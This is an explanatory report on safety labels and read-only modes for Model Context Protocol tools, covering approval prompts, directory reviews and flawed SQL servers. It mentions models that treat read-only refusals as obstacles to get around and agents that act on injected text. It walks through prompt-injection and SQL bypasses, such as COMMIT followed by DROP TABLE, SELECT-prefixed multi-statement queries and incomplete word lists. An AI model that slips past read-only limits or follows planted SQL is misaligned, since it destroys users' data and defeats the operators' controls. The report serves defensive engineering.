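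Of the 41 SDKs and applications, 32 have no approval step by default. These are all 16 SDKs and 16 of the 25 applications, including Cline, Goose, LibreChat and n8n. Seven applications, including VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed, prompt the user before ordinary calls. Codex uses the labels to determine whether a call needs approval, and Qwen Code uses a language model to judge the call.

In 39 of the 41 applications, a destructive label changed nothing on the path examined. Some of these applications prompt the user whether or not the label is set, and the rest ignore it. The Model Context Protocol post uses a warning before the tool runs as its example of what the label is for, so developers who set the label may expect it to trigger a warning, though it does so in hardly any of these applications.

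SDKs can reasonably leave approval off by default, since a library can't know whether a person will be there to give it. Twelve of the 16 SDKs offer an approval option or a place to insert one, which the application's developer has to turn on. Some server authors assume that the developer has done so. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but most of the clients in this survey do not.

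A larger study had similar results. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) used language models to classify the code of 1,723 GitHub applications with at least ten stars. Of these, 37.2% had a blocking approval step, and 77.2% let users enable or disable servers or tools in advance. One in five had neither control, so the model could run any connected tool without approval.

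The 37.2% probably overstates how many applications ask by default. Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step in the code, while Yao and colleagues checked whether an ordinary call passes through one in a fresh installation. For example, Majeed and colleagues cite the desktop application 5ire as asking before each call, but Yao and colleagues list it as having no approval step by default. The approval step may be off in a new installation, or the teams may have read different versions. The larger sample also includes developers' testing tools and programs that only manage servers, and some of those have no end user to ask.

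### If applications followed the cautious default

Under MCP's schema, applications should assume that an unlabelled tool may be destructive. Yao and colleagues estimated what would happen if every application prompted users based on that assumption.

They began with 1,000 source-code repositories from the official MCP registry. Their program, the extractor, listed the tools and flagged those that looked dangerous, for instance because their names contained a word like "delete". The team drew 366 of the flagged tools and used language models to classify each one from its code. The models classified 269 as destructive, which here includes tools that send messages or move money.

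The researchers then paired each destructive tool with each of the 25 applications, which gave 6,725 pairs. They weighted the pairs so that each sampled tool represented others like it. For each pair, they checked whether the application prompts the user by default. If it doesn't, the outcome depends on the server, which may ask the user, refuse the call or run it.

In 60.7% of pairs, the tool runs with no enforced approval. If servers never requested approval or refused a call, the figure would be 64%, because 16 of the 25 applications have no approval step. The servers' own checks therefore lower it by only 3.3 percentage points.

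The researchers then changed one rule at a time and recalculated:

| Rule | Destructive tool runs without approval | Server refuses because it can't ask | User gets a prompt for a harmless flagged tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every application prompts unless a label marks the tool read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
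| Every destructive tool refuses unless the user confirms | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying servers' confirmation requests to the user achieves little because most destructive tools never send one. Making every tool refuse to run without confirmation eliminates unapproved calls, but most applications can't relay the request, so most pairs of application and tool would stop working. Some tools would also refuse calls that the user had already approved in the application.

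Prompting according to the labels does far better. The remaining 5.4% consists of destructive tools that are labeled read-only or non-destructive and whose servers don't request confirmation either. Because the application relies on the label, it lets these calls through without prompting the user.

The last column shows the drawback. It covers flagged tools that turned out to be harmless, which might include a `deploy_status` tool that only checks on a deployment. Users would get a prompt in 82.6% of those pairs, up from 32.5%, because most harmless tools don't have a label that would avoid one. The column leaves out tools that never looked dangerous, so it doesn't show how many prompts the shop's employee would see in a day.

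### How far the estimate reaches

The extractor missed most destructive tools, flagging only 54 of the 319 in the 40 repositories that the researchers reviewed in full. Some of the tools it missed had labels that declared them safe. Including the missed tools raises the remainder from 5.4% to at least 10.6% across all 41 products. The true figure could be higher, because the calculation assumes that tools the extractor never found have no labels and would therefore trigger a prompt.

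The starting figure depends even more on the choice of applications. Each application counts equally, however many people use it, and the main sample contains only open-source products. The researchers also coded seven closed-source applications from their documentation, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor. Adding them lowers the unapproved share from 60.7% to 47.5%. This is almost exactly the result of spreading the original unapproved pairs over 32 applications instead of 25, so all seven must have some check on nearly every destructive call by default. Someone who uses Claude Desktop is therefore much better protected than you would expect from the 60.7% figure.

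The server sample covers only three programming languages. The language models' labelling was a little too strict, since it counted some reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive.

The most important limit is that Yao and colleagues assume the server and the application are honest. They assume the model makes mistakes or acts on injected text, as four of the five models in their deletion experiment did. A malicious server would label its tools as safe, and under the proposed rule the application would run them without asking.

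### Too weak to trust, or good enough to use?

One can read these results as confirming that labels are too weak to rely on, because at least one destructive tool in twenty would still run without approval, and the user would have no sign that anything was wrong.

The labels might also become less accurate if applications began to act on them. Authors wrote the current labels when marking a tool as destructive had almost no effect, so they had little reason to mislabel one. If every application prompted for unlabelled tools, an author whose users complained could stop the prompts by changing one field. Many would label their tools correctly, as Taylor did, but some would probably label `query` as read-only.

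One could conclude the opposite, that imperfect labels would still be good enough. The proposed rule removes 91% of the unapproved pairs in the main sample. Counting the tools the extractor missed lowers this to 86% or less across all 41 products, which is still far more than any server-side change achieves without breaking most of the pairs.

I think the second reading is right about the default and the first is right about the labels, since nearly all the improvement comes from prompting when a reassuring label is missing. An application that ignored labels and prompted before every call would leave no pair unapproved. The labels remove some of those prompts, which leaves the 5.4% unapproved.

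For the flagged tools, users would get little in return, because labels would spare them a prompt in only 17.4% of the pairs with harmless tools. Labels should spare more prompts for ordinary lookups such as `list_orders`, which are easy for an author to label. But nearly half the tools in the census of hosted servers, excluding the largest publisher, had no label, and this rule would prompt users for all of them.

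### When people stop reading the prompts

In all these figures, Yao and colleagues counted a prompt as protection if a person had to decide, whether or not that person read the question. People who see too many prompts may start to approve them automatically or turn them off, a risk known as approval fatigue.

There is good evidence that people dislike approval prompts. Vaughan describes Codex users who either put up with constant interruptions for harmless lookups or turned off all prompts, including those for writes they wanted to review. Products increasingly let users avoid the prompts. VS Code, for example, lets them approve a command permanently, hand the decision to a model, or type `/yolo` to skip approvals for the session. The applications that Majeed and colleagues studied were about twice as likely to have an on-off setting that users choose in advance as a prompt before each call.

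This shows that people avoid prompts, but it doesn't measure how often they approve a harmful request. When Yao and colleagues discuss the drawbacks of more prompts, they cite research on browser security warnings, a comparable problem.

Their figures do allow a rough estimate of how bad fatigue would have to be. Under the proposed rule, 5.4% of pairs run unapproved, the server refuses in 0.7%, and the user gets a prompt in the other 93.9%. Suppose that every check in place today catches every harmful call, which is generous to the current defaults. The proposed rule would then do worse only if tired users approved more than 59% of the harmful calls they saw:

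(60.7 − 5.4) / 93.9 ≈ 0.59

Roughly the same threshold applies if users turn the prompts off instead of clicking through them. It is high enough to favour prompting for users whose application never prompts them. But Claude Desktop and VS Code already prompt their users, so more prompts would add little protection there and could make the existing ones easier to ignore.

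## Can someone other than the author check the label?

An application could more safely skip the prompt if someone other than the tool's author had checked the label. Companies that list MCP servers in directories already do some checking, and there are proposals for more. Most of these checks catch careless authors better than dishonest ones, because the operator of a hosted server can change the code after the check.

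### Review before listing

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a directory of MCP servers built by other companies. OpenAI lists the servers as parts of plugins, and Anthropic calls them connectors. Both companies require labels.

Under OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, `readOnlyHint` should be true only if the tool fetches or lists data and modifies nothing. It must be false for a tool that sends messages, starts jobs or writes logs. Taken literally, the clause about logs would stop almost every hosted tool from counting as read-only, so reviewers presumably apply it less strictly. `destructiveHint` must be true if the tool can do something irreversible, which includes sending a message. An email tool must therefore be labelled destructive, even though its author could reasonably call it non-destructive under MCP's own definition.

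The developer gives OpenAI the server's address, and OpenAI fetches the tool list and stores a copy, including the labels. The developer then writes a justification for each label. A justification can't override the label, so a tool with `readOnlyHint` set to false remains a write tool even if its author calls it "functionally read-only". The developer also supplies test prompts with expected responses and, if the server needs a login, a demo account. OpenAI reserves the right to run automated scans or manual reviews, but it doesn't promise to run each tool and check whether it changes anything.

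Reviewers do reject submissions over their labels. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer quotes a notice that some labels did not appear to match the tools' behaviour. According to the notice, every label also had to be explicitly true or false, so the problem may have been a label left empty. According to Anthropic, missing labels account for 30% of rejections from its directory. A program can easily detect a missing label, and the figure doesn't show how often anyone detects a false one.

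False labels matter in Anthropic's directory because Claude acts on them. According to Anthropic's checklist for connector authors, read-only tools can run without confirmation for each call, while destructive tools always prompt. The checklist also requires separate tools for reading and writing, much the same remedy that Mas Ruiz proposed for MongoDB's `aggregate`. For example, Anthropic rejects a tool that can send both GET and DELETE requests, even if its description explains the difference. But the rule is written in terms of HTTP methods, so a tool like `query` might get past it by sending SELECT and DROP TABLE with the same method. A separate rule for tools that accept free-form queries requires only that the description name the API or link to its documentation.

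By default, Anthropic scans a new connector automatically and lists it as "Community". It may then move connectors that look especially useful to "Verified" review, in which people run a functional test of each tool. To pass, a tool must return a successful response to valid input, which `list_orders` would do even if it also changed something. Anthropic tells users that Verified status is not a security audit and that developers can change their tools after review. Tools run the same way under either status, so a read-only label presumably skips the prompt even if only a program has scanned it.

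Both directories also rely on test accounts that the author provides. Reviewers could hardly test a hosted service without them, but a dishonest operator knows which account the reviewers use and can make the server behave correctly for that account.

### After the listing

After publication, OpenAI periodically fetches each server's tools and compares them with the published definitions. A new tool becomes available only after it passes automated checks. If a tool's definition has changed, users keep the old definition until the new one passes.

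Tool calls always go to the live server. OpenAI stores the tool's definition but not the server's code, and a developer who changes only the code doesn't need a new review. If the code behind `list_orders` began deleting old orders, these scans would miss the change because the definition would be the same.

The delay can also leave a tool with a false label even when its developer corrects the label promptly. Suppose a developer changes `get_messages` so that it marks messages as read, and sets `readOnlyHint` to false on the same day. The new code takes effect immediately, but ChatGPT keeps using the old definition, with its read-only label, until the update passes. OpenAI asks developers to keep their servers compatible with the published definition in the meantime. The safe order is to change the label first and the code only once the new label is live, because a write label on a tool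 that still only reads causes, at worst, extra prompts.

### Reading the code

A person or program can check the label by analyzing the code, starting at the function behind a tool and following it to every place where it changes a file, updates a table or sends a request. The result doesn't depend on which account the tester uses. In `query`, the analysis would show that SQL reaches the database unfiltered, which is enough to refute a read-only label without running anything. In `get_messages`, it would find the line that marks each message as read.

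Shi and colleagues' checker found nearly all the mismatches in its hand-checked test set. They recommend that client applications vet tools before making them available to the model. An application could run such a check itself or look up whether a tool has already passed one. Looking it up takes less work, since one organisation could analyse a package once for everyone who installs it.

The analysis covers only the version examined and misses any code that the package downloads when it runs. Many local servers mainly pass requests to someone else's service. The analysis can show that a tool sends a request to an email provider, but not what the provider does with it, because the analyst can't see the provider's code.

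An outside reviewer of a fully remote server can usually see only the tool definitions, which can omit relevant behaviour. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a program used only tool descriptions to predict how an attacker's text might reach a model through various tools. Evaluators compared the predictions with the source code and judged 35 of them, or 24.5%, implausible, often because the tool summarised outside content or reduced it to a count or an identifier, and the description did not mention this.

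Those errors were false alarms about prompt injection, so the figure isn't an error rate for read-only labels. But read-only labels have the same problem, since descriptions often leave out side effects too.

### Trying the tool on a copy

A tester can also run `list_orders` on a copy of the orders database and compare the tables before and after, as Bobadilla and colleagues did with a project's files. If even one call changes a row while nothing else is using the copy, the read-only label is false.

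A clean result is much weaker evidence. If a share *p* of calls write something, the chance of seeing no write in *n* independent calls is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a tool that writes in 1% of calls, the chance of 300 clean calls in a row is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If 300 test calls write nothing, that is reasonable evidence that fewer than one call in a hundred writes. This holds only if later calls resemble the tested ones, and an attacker will deliberately make them different.

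The state of the copy matters as much as the inputs. If every message in the test mailbox was already marked as read, a test of `get_messages` would miss that the tool marks messages as read. Other tools may write only on the first call of the day or only for paying customers. Reading the code first helps the tester work out which conditions to set up.

The comparison also covers only the places the tester checks. A tool that doesn't change the orders table may still send an email or create a record in another company's system. A tester can replace these outside services with dummy ones when the package runs locally, but not when the server is hosted.

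### Fixing the definition

Once somebody has approved a tool, an application can at least detect later changes to its label. The usual method is to compare hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from text. The application puts the definition of `list_orders` into a standard form, so that spacing and field order make no difference, and stores its hash. It repeats the calculation at each new connection. If `readOnlyHint` has gone from false to true, or a word of the description has changed, the hashes differ, and the application can refuse the tool or ask the user to approve it again.

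The hash covers only the tool's definition, so it still matches if the operator rewrites the code behind it. It also matches if the label was false from the start.

Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* page describes mcp-context-protector, a wrapper that stores a server's configuration on first use and requires manual approval of changes. This is most useful where nobody else keeps a history. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that the MCP registry keeps no versions of tool definitions, so its data can't reveal a changed label. In the fields the registry does track, 40.6% of servers with several versions had changed their meaning or destination under the same identifier, and 4.2% had moved to a different host. The study recommends that registries version tool definitions and that users consent again when a server's host changes. OpenAI's directory goes further on host changes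 by requiring the developer to submit a new plugin.

### Signing the definition

A stored hash shows that a definition has changed, but a digital signature can also show who wrote it. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signatures for both tool definitions and individual MCP messages. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the IETF that expires after six months unless someone renews it, and is not a standard.

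Under the draft, a tool's author signs the definition with a private key. The matching public key is in a "passport", a credential that ties the key to a web address. A "trust authority" issues the passport, and any organisation can set itself up as one, though each application chooses which authorities to trust. When the application connects to a server, it:

1. checks the signature against the author's public key;
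2. checks that the passport belongs to the right web address and, if the definition names an address, that the server is at that address;
3. compares the definition's hash with the one it stored earlier, or stores the hash if this is its first contact with the tool;
4. warns the user or rejects the tool if the hash has changed.

Whether the application warns or rejects by default depends on the connection's trust level, which ranges from 0 (no verification) to 4. It should warn at levels 1 and 2 and reject at levels 3 and 4. Tool definitions must be signed at level 3 and above. Level 4 also requires a security audit by the trust authority, which is the only step in the scheme where anyone examines the software itself.

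The draft defines a hash that covers a tool's name, description, input format and author's address, but not its annotations. A server could therefore change `readOnlyHint` from false to true without changing the hash. Message signatures would stop an outsider from altering the label on its way to the application, but they wouldn't stop the server. Adding the annotations to the signed object would make such a change detectable.

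No such addition would make the label true. Sharif writes that a signature proves who wrote a tool, not that the tool is safe, and that a malicious operator can validly sign a poisoned definition. A signature mainly helps when an attacker has taken over the server but doesn't have the author's key, or when someone copies a trusted tool's name. It also leaves evidence of who made a false claim, which may discourage a company with a reputation to lose.

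### Computing the label

Another approach is to have software compute the labels instead of letting authors set them by hand. The computed labels can only be as accurate as the information the software uses.

Appwrite, which provides databases and other back-end services for apps, has an MCP server with tools for about 25 services. *feat(mcp): centralise ToolAnnotations across public + SDK tool surface* (louzt, 2026), a contribution that Appwrite had not yet accepted in early August, uses the verb in each tool's name to classify the tool as read, write, delete or unknown, and sets its labels from that category. louzt points out that 30 tools with four hints each give 120 places to make a mistake. A single rule is easier to test, and new tools get labels without anyone having to remember to add them.

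The contribution includes tests that compare the program's classification with the server's existing one, so that any differences are noticed. But both classify tools by name, so both would count `get_messages` as a read even if it altered messages.

A tool's name doesn't help a reader check the label of a gateway such as `appwrite_call_tool`, which passes calls on to other tools. The first version of the contribution labelled it non-destructive, although it could run deletions. An automated code reviewer caught the mistake, and louzt then left `destructiveHint` empty so that applications would use MCP's cautious default. This is a sensible reading of MCP, but in a directory that requires an explicit true or false, as OpenAI's rejection notice did, the value would have to be true.

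One advantage of HTTP methods over names is that if a tool only sends GET requests to another company's service, that company, rather than the tool's author, promises that the requests are safe. But GET requests can still change data, as the 37signals delete links did. StackOne calls the method "a poor proxy" when one action involves several steps or can route to different operations, so it doesn't infer from the method whether an action is safe to repeat.

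StackOne's own labels come from the effects that developers declare for each action. The software sets `readOnlyHint` to true only if every declared effect is a read or a search. A developer would declare "execute" for an action like the shop's `query`, so it would never count as read-only. The rule for `destructiveHint` is looser, because only "delete" sets it to true. If a developer declares "write" for an action that overwrites the text of a support ticket, the action is labelled non-destructive, although MCP reserves that label for tools that only add things. The software ensures that the labels match the declared effects, but it doesn't check that the developer declared those effects correctly.

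### Tying the label to the permission

A label is more reliable when it comes from the permission the tool runs under. Suppose the shop's server kept one setting for each tool, either "read" or "write", and used it both to fill in `readOnlyHint` and to choose the database role for the call. If a developer wrongly set `query` to "read", the application would skip the prompt, but the database would reject DROP TABLE. If he later changed `list_orders` to also put orders on hold, the tool would fail the first time he tried it. To make it work, he would have to change the setting to "write", which would also change the label.

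This protects against an honest developer's mistakes. A malicious operator could still send "read" to the application and use the other role, unless whoever issues the credential also confirms what it allows.

*ETDI* (2025) comes close to this design. The tool's provider signs a definition that includes a version number and a list of the permissions the tool requires, and the application treats a tool with an invalid or missing signature as unverified. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, adds that ETDI uses the login standard OAuth to limit tools to authorised permissions, and that any functional change needs a new signature and renewed authorisation. An application could compute the read-only label from the permission list instead of using the author's label. The rule about functional changes is harder to enforce, because the provider of a hosted tool may be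 the only one who knows that its function has changed.

Permissions are often too coarse to produce accurate labels. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), by Sam Morrow of GitHub, describes this problem in GitHub's MCP server. A tool that looks at repositories needs no special permission for public ones, but for private ones it needs the `repo` permission, which also allows changes. A label computed from that permission would mark the tool as able to write, even if its code only reads. That error is on the safe side, but users would get needless prompts.

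### The interest group and the trust proposals

Any of these checks could be added to MCP through a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), the formal process for major changes. A group is now working on labels, but so far it has focused on what servers should be able to declare.

Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* (April 2026) sets up the Tool Annotations Interest Group under Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI. The group can recommend changes but can't adopt them. Its open questions include how labels should interact with trust and security.

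Morrow's SEP-1862 would let a tool's label depend on the call. Before calling `query`, the application would send the server the intended SQL and receive a label for that statement, such as read-only for a SELECT or destructive for DROP TABLE. This would avoid many prompts with a trustworthy server that sorts reads from writes correctly, but the application would still have to rely on the server's label. The proposal became a draft in February 2026, which in MCP's process means it had a sponsor.

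SEP-1913, by Morrow and Reichel, would label the data that tools return. For example, `list_orders` could label its results as private and as containing text from outsiders, and those labels would stay with the data for the rest of the session. The application could then require approval before any tool sent the data elsewhere. This proposal is also a draft, and Kapil Sharma of Microsoft has written experimental Python code for it, posted by kapil8811 in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*.

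SEP-1487, which proposes a label called `trustedHint`, has made less progress. In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog listed it as a "proposal", the status for ideas without a sponsor, and the charter does not list it among the group's four active proposals. Neither it nor SEP-1913 was on the MCP index of accepted and final proposals in late November 2026. If MCP adopted `trustedHint` as an ordinary annotation, the server would set its value, and the application would have to decide whether to trust that value too.

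## Can a server's read-only mode be trusted?

Many tool servers have a read-only mode that withholds or refuses write operations. Unlike a label, the mode itself blocks calls, even if the client application never asks the user for approval. How well it works depends on how the server distinguishes reads from writes.

Some servers sort their tools in advance and leave out the ones that write. If the shop's server offers `list_orders` and `delete_orders`, its read-only mode can drop `delete_orders`, leaving the agent no tool for deleting. This doesn't work for `query`, which can both read and delete. A server that keeps `query` in read-only mode has to check whether each SQL statement writes as it arrives, and several servers have got this badly wrong since 2025.

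### Leaving out the write tools

GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on by March 2026. According to the server's documentation (GitHub, 2026), starting it with the `--read-only` option limits it to read-only tools. The option overrides any list of requested tools, so `create_pull_request` is unavailable even to someone who requests it by name. GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide* calls the mode "a strict security filter".

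A server in read-only mode has to reject calls to the tools it removes from its list, because a model can guess a tool's name or have learned it in training. Classmethod tested this in July 2026 by calling `create_repository` on a server in read-only mode. The server returned an unknown-tool error, so the mode blocks that call.

In the source code that Classmethod quotes, the server keeps a tool in read-only mode only if the tool has labels and `readOnlyHint` is true. The server therefore enforces read-only mode with a field that MCP defines as a hint. This is reasonable up to a point, since GitHub writes both the tools and their labels and doesn't have to trust a third party, but a write tool falsely labeled as read-only would still get through.

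Suppose a developer makes a new version of `push_files` by copying the definition of `get_file_contents` and leaves `readOnlyHint` set to true. The server would still offer `push_files` in read-only mode, and VS Code would skip its approval prompt because of the same label. An agent could then push code to a repository without asking anyone.

GitHub makes this kind of mistake less likely by putting reads and writes in separate tools, so one label is accurate for every call to a given tool. `actions_get` and `actions_list` each take an argument that selects one of several lookups in GitHub's automation service. The operation that starts an automated job is in a separate tool, `actions_run_trigger`.

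Automatic tests help with part of the problem. *test(github): enforce explicit ReadOnlyHint on every mcp.Tool literal* (jluocsa, 2026) proposed a test that scans the server's source code and fails if any tool definition leaves out `readOnlyHint`. All 97 definitions passed. The test was meant to prevent needless approval prompts, and a missing label is harmless in read-only mode. The test only checks that a label is present, so it would accept the mislabelled `push_files`.

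Neon, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, gives each tool on its server a `readOnlyHint` for client applications and a separate field, `readOnlySafe`, which the server uses to filter tools in read-only mode. A mistake in `readOnlyHint` therefore doesn't make a tool available in that mode. The separation helps less when a developer misunderstands what a tool does, because the same person presumably sets both fields and would get both wrong.

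### A mode that never switched on

Neon's filter never ran, so the agent would have had every write tool even if the labels, the second field and the filter had all been correct. According to Neon's *Read-Only Mode Fix* (2026), the function that checked a user's login always set the read-only flag to false. Users whose access token allowed only reading could still use tools such as `create_project` and `delete_branch`. A request header meant to switch the mode on also had no effect.

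GitHub's server had the same problem when it ran over HTTP. An application can connect to the server that way, or it can start the server on the user's machine and exchange messages with it directly. *feat(http): enforce static CLI flags as upper bound for per-request filtering*, by SamMorrowDrums, explains that operators expected `--read-only` to work the same way in both cases. When he submitted the fix in March 2026, the HTTP version ignored the option, and any request could reach any tool.

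His fix builds the list of permitted tools once, when the server starts. Later requests can narrow the list but never add to it. In Neon's server, the request header takes priority over the permissions in the token. If that header can turn read-only mode off as well as on, whoever configures the client application can undo a limit that someone else put in the token. GitHub's rule avoids this problem because a second restriction can only remove tools.

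An operator can find faults like these in a few minutes by repeating Classmethod's test, which is to start the server in read-only mode and call a write tool on a throwaway project. The test needs to be run for every way of connecting, since GitHub's mode worked for one and not the other, and again after updates. Reading the configuration file is not enough, because GitHub's mode failed even though the configuration was correct.

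Operators also have to remember to turn the mode on. MongoDB's server leaves it off by default, so a new installation allows writes to the database. With the option `--readOnly`, the server runs only tools that read, connect or fetch descriptions of the data. This did not prevent writes through `aggregate`, the tool that was classified as a read but could save its results over existing data. Because `aggregate` accepts instructions that the agent composes freely, its classification could not show whether a particular call would write data.

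### The reference Postgres server

Anthropic published a reference MCP server for PostgreSQL in November 2024, as an example for other developers. Its `query` tool closely resembled the shop's: it ran any SQL and was described as read-only. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes how the server enforced this restriction and how an attacker could bypass it.

The server did not inspect the SQL. It relied on PostgreSQL's read-only transactions, in three steps:

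1. It took an open database connection from a shared pool and started a read-only transaction.
2. It sent PostgreSQL the SQL from the tool call.
3. It ended the transaction with ROLLBACK, a command that discards any changes, and put the connection back in the pool.

PostgreSQL rejects a plain `DROP TABLE orders` inside a read-only transaction. This design is attractive because PostgreSQL checks which commands write, so the server's author doesn't need to identify them.

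The server was vulnerable because the library it used to send SQL accepts several statements in one string, separated by semicolons. A string can therefore start with COMMIT, which ends the read-only transaction, and continue with DROP TABLE, which PostgreSQL then runs as an ordinary command. The server's ROLLBACK comes too late to undo the DROP and produces only a warning that no transaction is open.

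In Datadog's demonstration, someone using a company's chatbot asks it to run such a text, supposedly to prepare for a migration, and the database loses all its tables. PostgreSQL does not malfunction. The server sets the read-only limit through the same channel that carries the agent's SQL, so the SQL can remove it.

One of the two changes in Datadog's patch makes the server send the SQL as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to a single statement. A query therefore can't use COMMIT to end the transaction and then run another statement.

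The server also discards the connection after each call, so that settings that outlast a transaction don't carry over to later calls. Datadog showed that one call could set a one-millisecond time limit on queries, and slower queries on the same connection would then fail, even for other users. A restricted database role would have protected the orders table but would not have prevented this disruption.

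The fix was slow to arrive, and many users never received it. A researcher reported the flaw eight days after the first release. Datadog found it independently and reported it, with a patch, in April 2025. Zed Industries, which makes a code editor and maintained its own version of the server, released the fix the day it received it. Anthropic corrected its source code on 29 May, six months after the first report, and archived the server the same day as not ready for production.

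However, Anthropic did not publish a corrected package. In August 2025, people and automated systems were still downloading the flawed one about 21,000 times a week from npm, the JavaScript package library, and another 1,000 times a week from Docker Hub, which distributes ready-made software images. These figures overstate the number of users because automated builds download the same package repeatedly. But archiving the source code evidently did little to warn people who install a package by name.

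### Accidents and attacks

The flaw matters much more for deliberate attacks than for a model's mistakes. A model that wrongly treats the orders table as leftover data will probably send a plain DROP TABLE, which the unpatched server would have blocked. Even a script that opens its own transaction, drops the table and then commits would have failed, because PostgreSQL would have rejected the DROP before reaching the COMMIT. Only text that first ends the server's read-only transaction gets through, and a model will rarely write that by mistake.

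An attacker can choose the form of the SQL. In the shop, he could write it into a delivery note and rely on prompt injection to get the agent to send it. He doesn't need a login to the database, the server or the chat program.

A model that hasn't been hijacked may still treat a refusal as an obstacle to get around, as Lim and Neo's models did with read-only files. Lim and Neo didn't test databases, but PostgreSQL reports that the command cannot run in a read-only transaction, and a capable model can produce the command to end one.

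### Checks that cover part of the query

Many other servers inspect the SQL before sending it, and the simplest inspection checks only the first word. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a case from September 2025, also listed as CVE-2025-59333. The software company ExecuteAutomation had published a database server whose `read_query` tool ran any text that began with SELECT, whatever came after it, and rejected all other text.

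For PostgreSQL, the server used a library that accepts several statements in one call, so a second statement could follow the SELECT unchecked. Node.js Security traces a bypass in another server to the same assumption, that the library would run only one query per call.

This check is weaker than a read-only transaction, and an ordinary mistake can defeat it. Suppose the employee asks the agent to look for duplicate orders, and the agent writes a script that lists the duplicates with SELECT and then deletes them. The script begins with SELECT, so a server with this check would run all of it.

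ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their MySQL databases, had the same gap in a more elaborate check. According to Sawicki, who reported the flaw in *CVE-2026-48774*, its tool `run_sql_readonly` required an approved first word and searched the whole text for forbidden phrases. It then sent the text over a connection deliberately opened with support for multiple statements. Sawicki followed a harmless SELECT with a command to rename a table. ProxySQL returned only the result of the SELECT, but the table had been renamed.

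An employee who read that response would see the data she asked for. The only symptom was an error on the next query, because ProxySQL had left uncollected results on the connection. Sawicki repeated the test on three official releases, 4.0.6 to 4.0.8, and gives 4.0.9 as the fixed version. OSV's *CVE-2026-48774* lists versions 3.0.0 to 3.0.8 as affected instead, so operators of either series should check which version they run.

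A check can also miss text that reaches the query by another route. Akamai, an internet security company, used an AI-supported tool to review about 300 official MCP servers and presented the research in 2026. One of them, the server for the analytics database Apache Doris, verified each user's identity, assigned a clearance level and validated each query before running it.

The Doris tool also took a database name as a separate argument, which the server placed in front of the SQL without checking the name. Someone could put extra SQL in the name, and the validator checked only the first part of the combined text. Apache released a patch in December 2025, about a month after it learned of the problem.

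Akamai also found a server for Apache Pinot, another analytics database, that checked only that a query began with SELECT. Until October 2025, anyone who could reach the server over HTTP could use it without logging in. The developers then added a login option, which reduces the number of people who can exploit the faulty check but doesn't fix it. Akamai presents its cases as typical of a wider problem, but it doesn't say how many of the 300 servers had a read-only mode, so readers can't calculate a failure rate.

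The remedy for all these cases is to check exactly what the database will run. The server should assemble the final text first, refuse it if it contains more than one statement, and also turn off multiple statements in the library or the connection. It should separately check values such as database names against a list of real names. These are old rules for preventing SQL injection, in which an attacker puts commands into a field meant for data. Developers of agent tools may overlook them because the tool's purpose is to run SQL from outside.

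### Lists of forbidden words

Other servers search the text for words such as DELETE or DROP and reject it if they find one. AWS Labs, Amazon's collection of open-source projects, used a list of such words in its PostgreSQL server. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) attributes a flaw in the server's read-only mode to an incomplete list. An outsider could change data even in read-only mode by planting SQL in content that a logged-in user's agent would process. The omissions included a built-in PostgreSQL function that changes settings, according to HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*.

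Five days later, AWS disclosed a worse flaw in the same component. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) explains that the check allowed a form of PostgreSQL's export command that passes data to a program on the database machine. An attacker could use it to run operating system commands there while the MCP server was in its default read-only mode. The attack required a PostgreSQL server that the customer managed themselves and a database role with unusually broad rights. Version 1.1.7 of the MCP server fixed both flaws.

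A list of writing commands can easily miss an export, because an export only reads from the tables. Whoever writes such a list has to think of every command that could do harm, including those whose names don't suggest it. The list also goes out of date when the database gains new commands. ProxySQL's list omitted the commands for renaming tables, locking tables and ending other users' connections.

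A word search also rejects harmless queries. If the employee asks for orders whose delivery notes contain the word "delete", the SQL contains it too, and the server refuses the query. A column called `last_update` can also trigger a refusal if the server matches parts of words. Users who are refused often may switch off read-only mode, and the people who maintain the list are under pressure to shorten it.

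It is better for a server to list the commands it permits and refuse everything else than to list the commands it forbids. Somebody will notice if a harmless command is refused because it was left off the permitted list, but a dangerous command left off a forbidden list causes no symptom until an attacker finds it. MCP's cautious default for unlabelled tools follows the same principle. AWS keeps its list as an extra layer and describes a database role with minimal rights as the strongest control, because the role limits the damage from any SQL that gets past the list.

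Flaws like these may be common. In *MCP Servers for SQL*, Vivek (2026) reports that in July 2026 the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand published ways to bypass the read-only protection of 14 SQL servers. The servers included the official one for the MariaDB database, and some of the flaws allowed code to run on the database machine. The count of 14 is less certain than the cases with published advisories, because Vivek's account is second-hand, his company sells an alternative, and he dates Datadog's study eight months too late.

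The causes he lists are plausible, though, because they match those advisories. Some servers had incomplete lists of forbidden words, some allowed additional statements, and others pasted a tool's arguments straight into the SQL, as the Doris server did with the database name.

### Reads that change something

A server could permit only a single SELECT and still allow a change, because SQL queries can call functions, and a function can do almost anything. Suppose the shop's developer wrote a database function called `archive_orders`, which moves old orders to another table and returns the number it moved. An agent can call it with a SELECT, and checking the query's first word or searching the query for DELETE won't reveal the change.

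PostgreSQL's own functions can have side effects too. OSV's entry on the ExecuteAutomation server describes one that ends another user's database session. The reporter, Liran Tal, started a slow query, found its process number through the "read-only" tool and used the same tool to stop it. This changed no records but interrupted work in another session. The tool also exposed other users' running queries, which was a privacy problem because queries can contain customers' names.

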